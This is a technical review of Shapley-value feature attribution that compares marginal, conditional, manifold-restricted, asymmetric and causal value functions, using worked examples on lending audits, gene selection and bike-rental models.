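Suppose the model predicts these risks exactly, and each feature's global score is its mean SHAP value for the true label. Knowing both features raises the average probability of the true label from 0.50 to 0.59. This gain is the sum of the marginal scores, 0.105 for the disease and −0.015 for the treatment. The conditional scores have the same sum but are about 0.067 for the disease and 0.023 for the treatment.

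The negative score suggests that the model would do better without the treatment feature, but the feature is informative both alone and alongside severity. Marginal sampling lowers the predicted risk for patients who receive intense treatment because it doesn't account for most of them being severely ill. Every combination occurs in this example and every prediction is correct, so the model isn't extrapolating. Frye and colleagues explain that the problem is the weight marginal sampling gives to rare combinations. Improving the model's predictions far from the data therefore wouldn't fix it.

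Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from eight features whether an abalone, a kind of sea snail, was older than the median age. It was 78% accurate on test data. Seven of the features are weights and lengths that rise and fall together. One feature had a large negative marginal score, while all the conditional scores were positive. This result could come from extrapolation, from the weight given to rare combinations, or from both, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

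### How much extrapolation matters on real tables

In an extreme case, Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression that included products of pairs of features to the Boston housing data, which record house values and 13 features for 506 entries. The model predicted well on test data, with an $R^2$ of about 0.92. For one house, it predicted a value of 6.0, compared with an average house value of about 22.5 (both in thousands of dollars), but the SHAP value of the property tax rate was 448. By efficiency, the other features' SHAP values had to add up to about −465. The model's predictions were near −1,000 for some of the joined rows used to compute these SHAP values.

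Global scores were also inflated. The permutation importance of the share of land zoned for large plots fell from about 220 to about 0.7 when Borgonovo and colleagues restricted the shuffling to plausible values. They convert each feature to a normal scale, predict it from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors, and convert the result back. The restriction also removes importance that a feature shares with others, as in the ten-feature simulation, but the size of the drop and the absurd predictions suggest that the high score came mainly from extrapolation.

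Other models of the same data were less affected. The random forest's scores changed little, which makes sense because a forest only averages outcomes in its training data, so it can't predict −1,000. Borgonovo and colleagues describe the overall effect on their neural network as small too, although its score for access to highways was about four times as high without the restriction.

Standard Shapley estimators often evaluate impossible combinations, even on ordinary datasets. In *RelShap*, Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) looked for rules that a table's rows must obey, such as age determining life stage (young, middle or older). They counted how many of the coalitions evaluated by these estimators broke at least one rule. Across nine datasets, the average share ranged from 64% to 93%, depending on the estimator and which rules they counted.

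A broken rule changes a score only if it affects the model's output. When Lee and colleagues enforced the rules, the three highest-ranked features for a case changed by an average Jaccard distance of 0.38 to 0.57, depending on the rules. A distance of 0.5 means that one of the three features was replaced. Part of this change is ordinary instability in the rankings. The average distance ranged from slightly below a baseline for random changes to 0.17 above it. These rankings are local, and opposite changes for different cases could partly cancel in a global score.

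Analysts can also check how far their own model extrapolates. *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) proposes a test for random forests that shuffles a feature and measures the average distance between each shuffled row and the training rows in the same leaves. It compares this distance with the one obtained by shuffling an artificial feature that is independent of everything else. In simulations, the test detected strongly correlated features and also a pair that was uncorrelated but dependent (the sine and cosine of the same random angle). At a correlation of 0.25, it found little extrapolation, and permutation importance was hardly inflated. The test loses power when there are many features, because all distances then become similar. It also shuffles one feature at a time, so it covers only a few of the coalitions in a Shapley average.

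### When unrealistic inputs are legitimate

Whether a joined row is a problem depends on what the analyst wants to know. An engineer can build a beam with any width and thickness, even if no past design combined them, so marginal sampling is reasonable for a simulator that is accurate for all such combinations. Someone testing a model may also want to know how it responds to data-entry errors, such as the mistyped height in the duplicate-feature example.

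Rozenfeld defends marginal sampling more generally as sound in theory, and blames the errors on sparse data and models that extrapolate poorly. He considers these practical problems that analysts can often reduce, even when some feature combinations are impossible, but he leaves the remedies to later work. His defence fits Hooker and Mentch's simulation, where a better model would have given the right ranking, but it fits the treatment example less well because the model there was already perfect.

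Frye and colleagues reply that marginal sampling is a poor way to study a function because the inputs tested depend on the background rows rather than the analyst's choice. A complex model may behave erratically on any of these inputs. The defence also fails for a feature such as $X_3 = X_1X_2$, which can't change while $X_1$ and $X_2$ stay fixed. An analyst can avoid this problem by treating the calculation of such features as part of the model and explaining the original inputs.

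Users may not notice that the inputs are unrealistic. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts compared several kinds of Shapley explanation and gave the highest rating for clarity to one that draws each missing feature separately. Drawing features separately produces even more unrealistic rows than copying the missing values together. A method that ignores dependence may be easier to understand, but that doesn't make its scores more accurate.

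### Restricting marginal sampling to plausible regions

Some methods try to keep marginal sampling's focus on the model without its most unrealistic inputs. ManifoldShap, which Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, introduced, draws missing values as marginal sampling does but discards any joined row outside a plausible region $Z$:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}}) \,\big|\, (x_S, X_{\text{rest}}) \in Z\bigr].$$

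The region can be, for example, all points where the data density exceeds a threshold, or the smallest region that contains 99.9% of the data. In practice, the user trains a classifier to recognise it. ManifoldShap gives local scores, but the same classifier could filter the draws in SAGE.

If $Z$ includes everything, the method is marginal sampling, but narrowing $Z$ lets correlation influence the scores again. In the toy dataset, everyone is either tall and heavy or short and light. Suppose a model returns 1 for tall people and 0 for short ones. If we know only that someone is heavy, marginal sampling draws a short height half the time, so the average prediction is 0.5. A strict region excludes short, heavy people, which leaves only tall ones and raises the average to 1. Weight then gets a score of 0.25, although the model ignores it.

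Taufiq and colleagues measured both sides of the trade-off with two normal features whose correlation was 0.85. The first model simply returned $x_1$. A second model agreed with it inside a region containing 99.9% of the data but also depended on $x_2$ outside it. They computed local scores for 500 cases and counted how often $x_2$ had the larger one:

| Method | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
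| Marginal | 0% | More than 50% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | About 10% |

Conditional sampling gave $x_2$ the larger score in more than 30% of cases even for the first model. The comparison favours methods close to marginal sampling, because Taufiq and colleagues treated the first model's marginal scores as correct. Someone who wanted to know what $x_2$ reveals about the output wouldn't consider the score it gets from conditional sampling an error.

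An alternative is to give unlikely rows less weight. In Joint Baseline Shapley, which Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, the value of a coalition is the model's output multiplied by the density of the data at that point:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\text{rest}})\,p(x_S, x'_{\text{rest}}),$$

where $x'$ is a fixed baseline. There is also a version that averages over many baselines. Changing the model where data are rare then has little effect on the scores. Yeh and colleagues prove that this is the only value function that satisfies their axioms for respecting both the model and the data.

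Taufiq and colleagues object that the scores explain the product $f(x)p(x)$ and not the model. Suppose $f(x) = \exp(x_1^2/2)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent standard normal features. The density is proportional to $\exp(-x_1^2/2 - x_2^2/2)$, so $x_1$ cancels out of the product. The feature $x_1$ therefore gets a score of zero, although it is the only feature the model uses. The scores also no longer add up to the difference between the prediction and the model's average output.

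RelShap, the method of Lee and colleagues, excludes only rows that break explicit rules. It doesn't need a density estimate, and it can take the rules from a database's structure or find them in the data. In one test, the model's prediction depended only on age for every valid row, but also on life stage when the two features contradicted each other. Contradictions occurred in 31.8% of the coalitions under ordinary Kernel SHAP, 5.1% under ManifoldShap, 4.8% under estimated conditional sampling and none under RelShap. RelShap always scored age higher than life stage, while the other methods sometimes scored life stage higher.

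This test suits RelShap because a single exact rule separates valid rows from invalid ones. Most features depend on each other more loosely. No exact rule excludes a height of 193 cm with a weight of 50 kg, so RelShap, which uses marginal sampling by default, would still include such people. RelShap can also apply false rules. In a small dataset where no two people share an age, age appears to determine every other feature. Lee and colleagues warn that such spurious rules would distort the explanations, so they have users inspect the rules before applying them.

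## Should an unused but correlated feature receive credit?

In the earlier lending example, the model ignores education, which gets a score of zero under marginal sampling but a positive one under conditional sampling. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum use a similar example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* to argue that only the zero is correct. Other researchers think such a feature deserves credit because it reveals what the model will predict.

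### Arguments for zero

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum start by distinguishing a person's true features from the numbers that a program receives. A borrower's true income may depend on her education, but the program receives only two numbers, and anyone can change one without changing the other. The only causal fact the argument needs is that these inputs cause the output, so it doesn't matter how the true features affect each other.

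On this view, explaining a prediction means working out what happens when someone sets some of the inputs by hand. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, $do(X_S = x_S)$ stands for setting the inputs in $S$ to the values $x_S$. Doing so has no effect on the other inputs, which keep their usual joint distribution. The expected output is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\bigr],$$

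which is the marginal value function. The derivation never assumes that the features are independent, because the intervention itself breaks the link between them. It follows that Kernel SHAP's shortcut was the right calculation all along, and that replacing it with a better estimate of the conditional expectation makes the scores worse.

The derivation is correct, but it assumes that explaining a prediction means intervening on the inputs. The conditional expectation is the better answer for someone who knows only a borrower's education and wants to guess what the model will predict, because that person isn't changing any input.

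The experiments in the paper can't show whether the premise is right. They compare marginal and conditional local scores with $b_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$ for linear models, using simulated normal features and smartphone sensor measurements. The marginal scores came much closer to this standard. But for a linear model the standard is the exact marginal Shapley value, so the conditional scores were bound to differ from it whenever the features were correlated.

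Sundararajan and Najmi also argue, from the axioms, that an unused feature should get no credit. Shapley's dummy axiom applies to the value function $v$, so it allows an unused feature to get credit when $v$ is a conditional expectation. They want the axiom to apply to the model $f$ instead, so that a feature scores zero if changing it never changes $f$, whatever values the other features take. This is mainly because people will misread any other score. For example, if a regulator forbids the use of a feature, a large conditional score could convince the regulator that a model is sensitive to that feature even though the model doesn't use it.

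Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate the problem with a linear model of diabetes progression, trained on data from 442 patients. They used Lasso, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero and here kept only three of the ten features. The other seven still received conditional scores. However, they estimated the conditional averages from patients whose values matched exactly. When a patient's value for some feature is unique, that feature identifies the patient and so determines the prediction, even if it is unrelated to the outcome. They note that a tiny amount of noise in the data would make all ten scores identical. Some of the credit to the seven unused features may therefore come from this estimator and not from real correlation. A perfect estimator would give credit only to features that carry information about the prediction.

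Rozenfeld makes a stronger claim, that using conditional scores confuses correlation with causation. With two features, the conditional score is the average of the scores from two causal models, one in which $x_1$ affects $x_2$ and one in which $x_2$ affects $x_1$. At least one is usually false. This is a good reason not to read a conditional score as a causal effect. It is a weaker objection to reading the score as a measure of information, because education can help predict income whichever causes the other.

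### Arguments for sharing credit

In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland instead propose that a coalition's value, $v(S)$, should resemble the model's prediction for a person when only the features in $S$ are known. As with SAGE, the best guess of that prediction under squared error is the conditional expectation.

Aas, Jullum and Løland applied ordinary Kernel SHAP and a conditional version of it to a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 summaries of customers' bank accounts. For one customer, a group of related features raised the predicted risk more than any other group under the conditional version, but lowered it the most under ordinary Kernel SHAP. The true scores were unknown, and the researchers trusted the conditional scores because those had been more accurate in simulations. But the simulations defined the true score as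 the conditional Shapley value, so they favoured conditional sampling, just as the linear experiments favoured marginal sampling.

A remark in the same paper supports giving an unused feature no credit. In an appendix on the axioms, Aas, Jullum and Løland write that a nonzero score for a feature with no influence on the prediction "would be very odd". Yet their own definition produces such scores whenever an unused feature is correlated with a used one. The definition is consistent with the remark only if "influence" includes the information a feature carries about the others.

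Frye and colleagues accept this wider meaning. They build on the earlier point that models with the same predictions on real data have the same conditional scores but can have different marginal ones. If the other features determine a person's gender, a developer can replace gender in the model with a formula based on those features. This brings gender's marginal score to zero but leaves any gender bias in place.

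Their census experiment showed how easily a developer could do something similar. They produced the second network, whose marginal score for sex was zero, by training the first one further with an extra penalty on any change in the output when they switched a person's recorded sex.

The drug survey supports the claim that conditional scores measure information. The conditional scores of one random forest agreed with those from retraining a forest for each of the 1,024 coalitions. The original forest predicted LSD use with 82% accuracy, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common answer. The test is good evidence that conditional scores can show which drugs predict LSD use, but it provides little evidence of how the original forest would respond if someone changed one answer on the form, the response that marginal scores are meant to describe.

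### Loan applicants and leukaemia genes

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues tested the two versions on tasks where a useful explanation should lead to a measurable result.

The first task used records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which is linear in the log odds of default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by their local scores and set up to ten of them to their average values, one at a time from the top. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking.

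This result holds because setting a feature to its mean in a linear model lowers the output by $b_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$, which is its marginal score, so no other ranking can lower the risk faster than ranking by marginal scores. Conditional scores do worse because they can rank first a feature that the model ignores. Suppose the risk is $2x_1$, where $x_1$ is the applicant's debt, and the model doesn't use the number of credit cards, $x_2$. Both features are standardised, and their correlation is 0.8. For an applicant with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, the conditional scores are 0.4 for debt and 1.6 for cards. Yet reducing the debt to the average would lower the output by 2, while closing the extra cards would not change it.

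A marginal score can also mislead applicants when the model isn't linear. Kumar and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ is standard normal and higher outputs are better. The average output is 0 and an applicant with $x = 1$ gets 2, so the feature's score is 2. The applicant may take a positive score for an above-average value to mean that raising $x$ further would help, but the output is already at its maximum. Conditional scores have the same problem here, because they are identical to marginal scores when there is only one feature.

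The second task was to find genes that affect an outcome. Chen and colleagues started with measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and chose 40 genes at random. They then simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those 40 measurements plus noise. They trained a Lasso model on the simulated responses and ranked all the genes by mean absolute SHAP, once with conditional values and once with marginal values. Down to each position in the list, the conditional ranking included more of the 40 genes than the marginal one, and both did better than a random order.

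Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, which may include the causal one. Suppose the causal gene has a correlation of 0.9 with a second gene, and Lasso keeps only the second. The causal gene's marginal score is then zero, but its mean absolute conditional score is about 72% of the second gene's if both are normally distributed, far above the scores of genes unrelated to the outcome. However, conditional scores also credit the wrong gene when Lasso has kept the right one. They are therefore useful for choosing genes to test in the laboratory, but a high score doesn't show that a gene is causal.

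Chen and colleagues then changed the model instead of the sampling rule. Like Lasso, Elastic Net is a linear method, but it also penalises the squares of the coefficients, so it shares weight among correlated genes. Marginal scores for an Elastic Net model recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal scores for the Lasso model, and about as many as conditional scores for the Lasso model. Computing the conditional scores took six hours on a laptop, while tuning and training the Elastic Net took seconds.

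This comparison suggests that the marginal scores described the Lasso model correctly, and that the model represented the biology poorly. A researcher who wants to learn about genes can choose a different model, but an auditor who has to examine a particular lender's model can't.

### Auditing a model that uses postcodes

Lenders and employers often try to avoid discrimination by leaving protected attributes, such as race or gender, out of their models. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls this ineffective because other features carry the same information. For example, a name on a CV can reveal gender. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) adds postcodes, surnames and occupations as examples, and notes that using a model trained on them can arguably still count as direct discrimination.

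Suppose a town has two groups of equal size. Of group 1, 90% live in the north and 10% in the south, and for group 2 the shares are reversed. The correlation between group and postcode is then 0.8. Three models predict each applicant's risk of default, in percent:

| Model | North, group 1 | North, group 2 | South, group 1 | South, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode only | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
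| Group only | 19 | 11 | 19 | 11 |
| Both | 16 | 24 | 6 | 14 |

The next table gives the global scores for squared error, with the model's own output as the outcome. It also shows how much higher the predicted risk is for group 1 than for group 2, first on average and then between neighbours in the same district.

| Model | Marginal: postcode, group | Conditional: postcode, group | Average gap | Gap between neighbours |
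|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode only | 25, 0 | 17, 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Group only | 0, 16 | 5.12, 10.88 | 8 | 8 |
| Both | 9, 0 | 6.12, 2.88 | 0 | −8 |

For the first model, the marginal score for group is zero. This is correct in the sense that the model treats neighbours alike, but it hides the fact that group 1's predicted risk is 8 points higher on average. The conditional score of 8 alerts the auditor that group membership helps to predict the model's output. (It matches the 8-point gap only by coincidence.)

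The second model has the same average gap but uses the protected attribute directly. Marginal scores clearly distinguish the two models, but conditional scores don't, because they credit both features in both models. An auditor with only the conditional scores could see that the attribute is associated with the predictions, but not whether the model uses the attribute itself or a proxy.

Both versions can mislead readers about the third model. It predicts a risk 8 points lower for people in group 1 than for their neighbours in group 2, and this difference exactly offsets the effect of living in the north. The marginal score for group is zero even though the model uses the attribute, as happened to $x_2$ in the earlier model $2x_1 - 1.6x_2$. Mean absolute SHAP with marginal sampling would detect this use, giving group a score of 4. The conditional score is positive although the two groups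 have the same average predicted risk.

In this setting, if the conditional score for the group feature is exactly zero, the two groups' average predictions must be equal. A feature's conditional contributions can't be negative, so a zero score means that every contribution is zero. This includes the group feature's contribution when it comes first, which is the variance of the two groups' average predictions. A positive score doesn't prove that the averages differ, as the third model shows.

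Both gaps are easier to measure directly. An auditor can compare the two groups' average predictions, then switch each applicant's group entry, leaving everything else alone, and see how the predictions change. Chen and colleagues suggest using conditional scores to detect hidden use of a sensitive feature, but they also acknowledge that simpler tools such as correlation analysis can find proxies.

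The scores can't show whether a proxy is justified, either. If the first model used two income bands instead of two districts, and income had the same correlation with group, all its scores would stay the same. Yet a regulator might well accept income as a reason for higher predicted risk and reject postcode.

### Objections to both versions

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a catch-22, because each has serious defects. Besides making the model extrapolate, marginal sampling can help a developer deceive an auditor. They cite work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real cases but behave differently on the artificial rows that Kernel SHAP creates, so the explanations made these models look fair.

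Their main objection to conditional scores, apart from the difficulty of estimating them, is that they depend on which features the analyst includes. Suppose the lender in the first audit model stores the district twice, once as a code and once as a name. Group membership contributes 16 when it comes first and nothing once either version of the district is known. With one copy of the district, group membership comes first in half of all orders and scores 8. With two copies, it comes first in a third of them and scores 5.33. With $k$ copies, it scores $16/(k+1)$. The lender could therefore make the protected attribute look less important by adding redundant columns, without changing any predictions.

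The dependence on the feature list also explains why linearity seems to fail in an example from Sundararajan and Najmi. Conditional scores are linear as long as the list stays the same, but the example changes it. A rare case has $x = y = 5$, while almost all others have $x = 1$ and $y$ equal to 1 or 2. Sundararajan and Najmi explain $y^2$ with $y$ as the only feature, which gives $y$ a conditional score of 22.5, and $x$ with $x$ as the only feature, which gives $y$ nothing. When they explain the sum $y^2 + x$ with both features, $y$ scores 13.25 instead of 22.5. If both features are included each time, $y$ scores 11.25 for $y^2$ and 2 for $x$, which add up to 13.25.

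Kumar and colleagues also raise problems unrelated to correlation. If a model multiplies independent features that all have a mean of zero, each feature gets an equal share of the prediction, even if one has a value of 10 and another 0.1. They also cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood the output of the SHAP package but still used it to judge whether a model was ready for deployment. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are not a suitable general solution for measuring feature importance.

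Chen and colleagues reply that having two versions is not a flaw, because people need them for different purposes. Marginal scores are "true to the model" and suit an applicant who wants to know why a lender's model rejected her. Conditional scores are "true to the data" and suit a scientist who cares about the genes rather than the model.

The reply answers the complaint that there is no single right choice, but it doesn't remove the defects of either version. Marginal scores still depend on extrapolation, and conditional scores still depend on the feature list. Some purposes also don't clearly favor one version. The auditor in the lending example, like the applicant, has a fixed model to examine, but also wants to know how its predictions relate to group membership in the real population. Chen and colleagues suggest avoiding the choice by rewriting the model in terms of independent underlying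 factors, so that both versions give the same scores, but they leave this to future work.

### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about whether marginal or conditional scores should be the standard. Jullum and colleagues, who maintain the shapr package, say that marginal scores are known to mislead when features are highly dependent. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) mainly uses conditional scores, although its method also works with marginal ones. It describes the dispute as one between a model's dependence on information and its dependence on the algebra of its formula, a distinction from Jethani and colleagues.

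Gnasso prefers conditional scores for questions about information but treats conditional and marginal scores as different targets. In his simulation, both estimators were correct about their own targets, so more data wouldn't resolve the dispute. He used a model that ignores $x_2$, which has a correlation of 0.8 with a feature the model does use. He then generated 60 datasets of 500 rows. The 95% confidence interval for the conditional score of $x_2$ excluded zero in all 60. The interval for the marginal score excluded zero in only 5%, as expected when the true score is zero.

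*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore endorses a recommendation, which it credits to Sundararajan and Najmi, that papers name the value function they compute. The label "SHAP values" alone doesn't identify the function, because the original SHAP paper defined one version and its software computed the other.

Sometimes limited access to the model decides the question. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) introduces a method for people who have a dataset and a model's predictions but can't run the model on new inputs. They can't use marginal sampling, which needs the model's output for rows that aren't in the data, so only explanations that are true to the data remain possible. An outside auditor with only this access could still measure the average gap in predictions between two groups, but couldn't test how switching the group entry changes a prediction.

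*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that switching to another version of the Shapley value doesn't help when two correlated features have similar effects, because models trained on similar data will rank them differently either way. In its experiment, the ranking flipped at a rate of 0.48 in one setting and 0.34 in the other, where 0.5 would be random. This evidence is limited because the second setting was the SHAP package's interventional mode, which the paper warns isn't a definitive test of conditional scores.

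When $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.95, their ranking reverses between the models $2x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 + 2x_2$ under both marginal and conditional sampling. But the gap between their scores in each model is 3 under marginal sampling and only about 0.3 under conditional sampling. An auditor who looked only at the ranking would miss the near tie under conditional sampling.

*FADO* (2026) objects to reading either version as a description of how the world works. Both explain the fitted model, not the process that produced the data. This is easy to forget because marginal sampling is also called "interventional". If education raises income, giving people more education would also change their incomes, but marginal sampling changes the education entry without changing the income entry. Shapley methods that aim to describe such real-world effects need a causal graph of the features.

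## Can causal knowledge decide how correlated features share credit?

Borrowers' education and income could be correlated because schooling leads to better-paid jobs, because money pays for schooling, or because wealthy parents provide both. These causal structures can all produce the same joint distribution of the two features. Conditional sampling uses only that distribution, so it gives the same scores in every case. Several methods use outside knowledge about causes to tell the cases apart.

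In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) consider changing a feature in the world, such as a person's education. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, in their defence of marginal sampling, consider changing only the model's input for that feature. If education raises income, changing a person's actual education can change the output of a model that uses only income.

### Asymmetric Shapley values

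Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep conditional sampling but give unequal weights to the orders of adding the features:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(\text{before}_i \cup \{i\}) - v(\text{before}_i)\bigr],$$

where $\text{before}_i$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. In their main version, $w$ is zero for any order that puts an effect before a known cause, and equal for all the others. Suppose genes affect tumour stage, and nothing is known about how age relates to either. Three of the six orders remain, those in which genes come before stage. A cause then gets credit for everything it reveals about its effects, and an effect gets credit only for what it adds. The scores still satisfy efficiency, linearity and the dummy axiom, but not symmetry.

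Frye, Rowat and Feige tested this on a model of the census income data. They put age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small conditional score but the largest asymmetric one, worth about 3% of the model's accuracy, because it helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours.

The order can also be reversed. A university might accept that gender affects admissions through the choice of department, but not in any other way. To test for other effects, Frye and colleagues put department before gender, so that gender gets credit only for what it adds once the department is known. They simulated two sets of applicants in which most women chose the more competitive department. In the fair set, gender affected admission only through department, and 62% of men and 38% of women got in. In the unfair set, men were also twice as likely to have a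 referral that the data didn't record, and the rates were 64% and 36%. Although the admission rates were almost the same, gender's score was about zero for a model trained on the fair data and clearly positive for one trained on the unfair data.

The same approach separates the three models from the postcode audit. The table shows what group membership adds in each order:

| Model | Group before postcode | Group after postcode | Average (conditional score) |
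|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode only | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| Group only | 16 | 5.76 | 10.88 |
| Both | 0 | 5.76 | 2.88 |

The first column is zero only when the two groups have the same average prediction, and the second is zero only when the model treats neighbours alike. The conditional score averages the two columns, which obscures both results.

The causal order of features is sometimes certain, as in a time series. Frye and colleagues trained a network to recognise seizures in one-second brain recordings with 178 time steps. Marginal scores averaged over all orders spread the credit across the whole recording. When the steps were added in time order, with conditional sampling, the scores fell about a hundredfold after the first 25 steps. The sum of the scores up to each step closely matched the accuracy of a separate model trained on the recording up to that step.

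### Causal Shapley values

Heskes and colleagues keep all the orders and change the value function instead:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr],$$

where $do$ now refers to an intervention in the world. Setting a feature changes its effects but not its causes. If the full causal graph is known and has no hidden common causes, the missing features have the distribution

$$P\bigl(X_{\text{rest}} \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr) = \prod_{j \notin S} P\bigl(X_j \mid \text{direct causes of } X_j\bigr).$$

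Causal sampling starts with the missing features that have no causes and works towards the effects. It draws each feature based on its direct causes, whether they are known or already drawn, and ignores its effects. If education causes income and only income is known, it draws education from its overall distribution, however high the income is. Causal sampling can thus produce the same unrealistic rows as marginal sampling, and the model still has to extrapolate.

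Few users know the full causal graph, so Heskes and colleagues let them sort the features into ordered groups and state whether the correlations within each group come from a common cause or from mutual influence. Setting one feature changes the others in its group only if the features influence each other. When all the features are in one group, the method reduces to marginal sampling if the correlations come from a common cause and to conditional sampling if they come from mutual influence. Jullum and colleagues' shapr package offers both asymmetric and causal Shapley values, and users supply the same kind of partial order.

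*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes and colleagues, 2020) compares explanations of a model's predictions of daily bike rentals for 10 October and 3 December 2012. Both days were about 13 °C, which is cool for October and warm for December, and the model predicted roughly 6,100 and 6,200 rentals. Marginal scores gave almost the same explanation for both days, based on temperature. Asymmetric scores mainly credited the season, and causal scores credited both season and temperature. Heskes and colleagues prefer the causal scores because they seem closer to how people assign causes, but they did not test this with users. In the paper's published NeurIPS reviews, one reviewer objects that two predictions and two features are weak evidence.

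### One chain under four rules

Suppose that education, $x_1$, causes income, $x_2$, that the two have no common cause, and that the model is $f = 2x_2$. This is the earlier lending example with the features renumbered, so their correlation is again 0.8 and the total to divide is 4.

Income alone determines the output, so education contributes nothing when it is added after income. When education is added first, marginal sampling still predicts 0, while the other rules predict $1.6x_1$, which reduces the loss by 2.56.

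| Rule | Education adds when first | Education adds when second | Education's score | Income's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Conditional | 2.56 | 0 | 1.28 | 2.72 |
| Causal | 2.56 | 0 | 1.28 | 2.72 |
| Asymmetric | 2.56 | Order excluded | 2.56 | 1.44 |

Heskes and colleagues derive the same pattern for local scores. Education gets none, half or all of the credit for its indirect effect. They also compare other causal structures with the same joint distribution. In the lending example, education's global scores would be:

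| Source of the correlation | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education causes income | 0 | 1.28 | 2.56 | 1.28 |
| Income causes education | 0 | 1.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Common cause | 0 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 0 |
| Each affects the other | 0 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 |

Only the last two columns depend on the causal structure. Causal scores distinguish a common cause from mutual influence, but asymmetric scores don't, because neither structure rules out any ordering of the features. Causal scores give education credit only when changing education would change income.

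In the first row, the causal and conditional scores agree because the model doesn't use education. For a linear model $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ in which $x_1$ causes $x_2$, the local causal scores are

$$\phi_1 = b_1x_1 + \frac{r}{2}b_2x_1, \qquad \phi_2 = b_2x_2 - \frac{r}{2}b_2x_1.$$

Conditional sampling also transfers $\tfrac{r}{2}b_1x_2$ of credit from $x_1$ to $x_2$. Causal sampling drops this transfer because changing an effect doesn't change its cause. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives a numerical example of a chain in which $X$ causes $M$ and $M$ causes $Y$. When $Y is predicted from $X$ and $M$, both sampling methods give each feature a score of 0.25. When $M$ is predicted from $X$ and $Y$, $X$ scores about 0.31 under conditional sampling and 0.375 under causal sampling.

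Even when everyone agrees that education causes income, education's score can be 1.28 or 2.56, depending on whether the calculation counts the order in which income comes first. The causal graph doesn't determine that choice. Heskes and colleagues suggest that asymmetric weights may suit a clear sequence in time, and that equal weights are safer when the graph may be wrong.

### CAGE

Breuer, Sauter and colleagues (2024), in *CAGE*, apply causal sampling to global scores. The name stands for causality-aware Shapley values for global explanations. A coalition's value is minus the model's expected loss when the prediction is the average after an intervention:

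$$v(S) = -\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)],\, Y\bigr)\bigr].$$

The algorithm differs from SAGE's only in how it fills in missing features. For each draw, it goes through the groups of features in causal order. In a group with a common cause, it draws each missing feature separately, given the features in the groups that cause it. In a group with mutual influence, it also conditions on the group's known members and draws the missing ones by Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly redraws each value given the others. Drawing features separately in a common-cause group is an approximation, because two features with a common cause stay correlated when neither is set. With a nonlinear model, this can change the scores, as it did for the temperatures in the weather-station example.

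Breuer and colleagues list four properties:

- The scores add up to the reduction in loss from all the features.
- A feature that is causally irrelevant to the outcome, whatever the other features are set to, scores zero.
- Two features with the same causal effect on the outcome, whatever the others are set to, get the same score.
- The scores are a weighted least-squares approximation to the effects of intervening on each coalition.

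The proof of the second property assumes that the feature has no effect on the model's prediction, which is a different condition. In the house-price example, the house number has no effect on the price, but the model uses it. The features are independent, so CAGE gives the same scores as SAGE, and the house number scores −1. The third property needs the same correction. The fourth also needs correcting, because CAGE's scores are in units of loss and can only approximate the coalitions' values, not the expected outcome.

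Breuer and colleagues tested CAGE on three simulated datasets with linear regressions and small neural networks. When three independent features caused the outcome directly, CAGE and SAGE agreed. In the second dataset, $x_2$ was the sum of $x_1$, $x_3$ and noise, and the outcome was $x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3$ plus noise. For the linear regression, SAGE ranked $x_2$ first and CAGE ranked it last. Breuer and colleagues explain that $x_1$ and $x_3$ completely account for $x_2$.

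The published equations don't support this ranking. If the regression has learned the true coefficients, and $x_1$ and $x_3$ have standard deviations of 1 and 2, the total to divide is 49. Knowing only $x_2$ gives the prediction $2x_2$ (after centring the features), which misses only $x_1 + x_3$ and removes 44 of the 49. The exact scores for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are:

| Rule | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
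|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SAGE | 3 | 34 | 12 |
| CAGE | 5 | 24 | 20 |
| Asymmetric | 9 | 4 | 36 |

CAGE should therefore reduce the credit $x_2$ gets but still rank it first. Only asymmetric weights would rank it last, so the reported ranking probably comes from the implementation.

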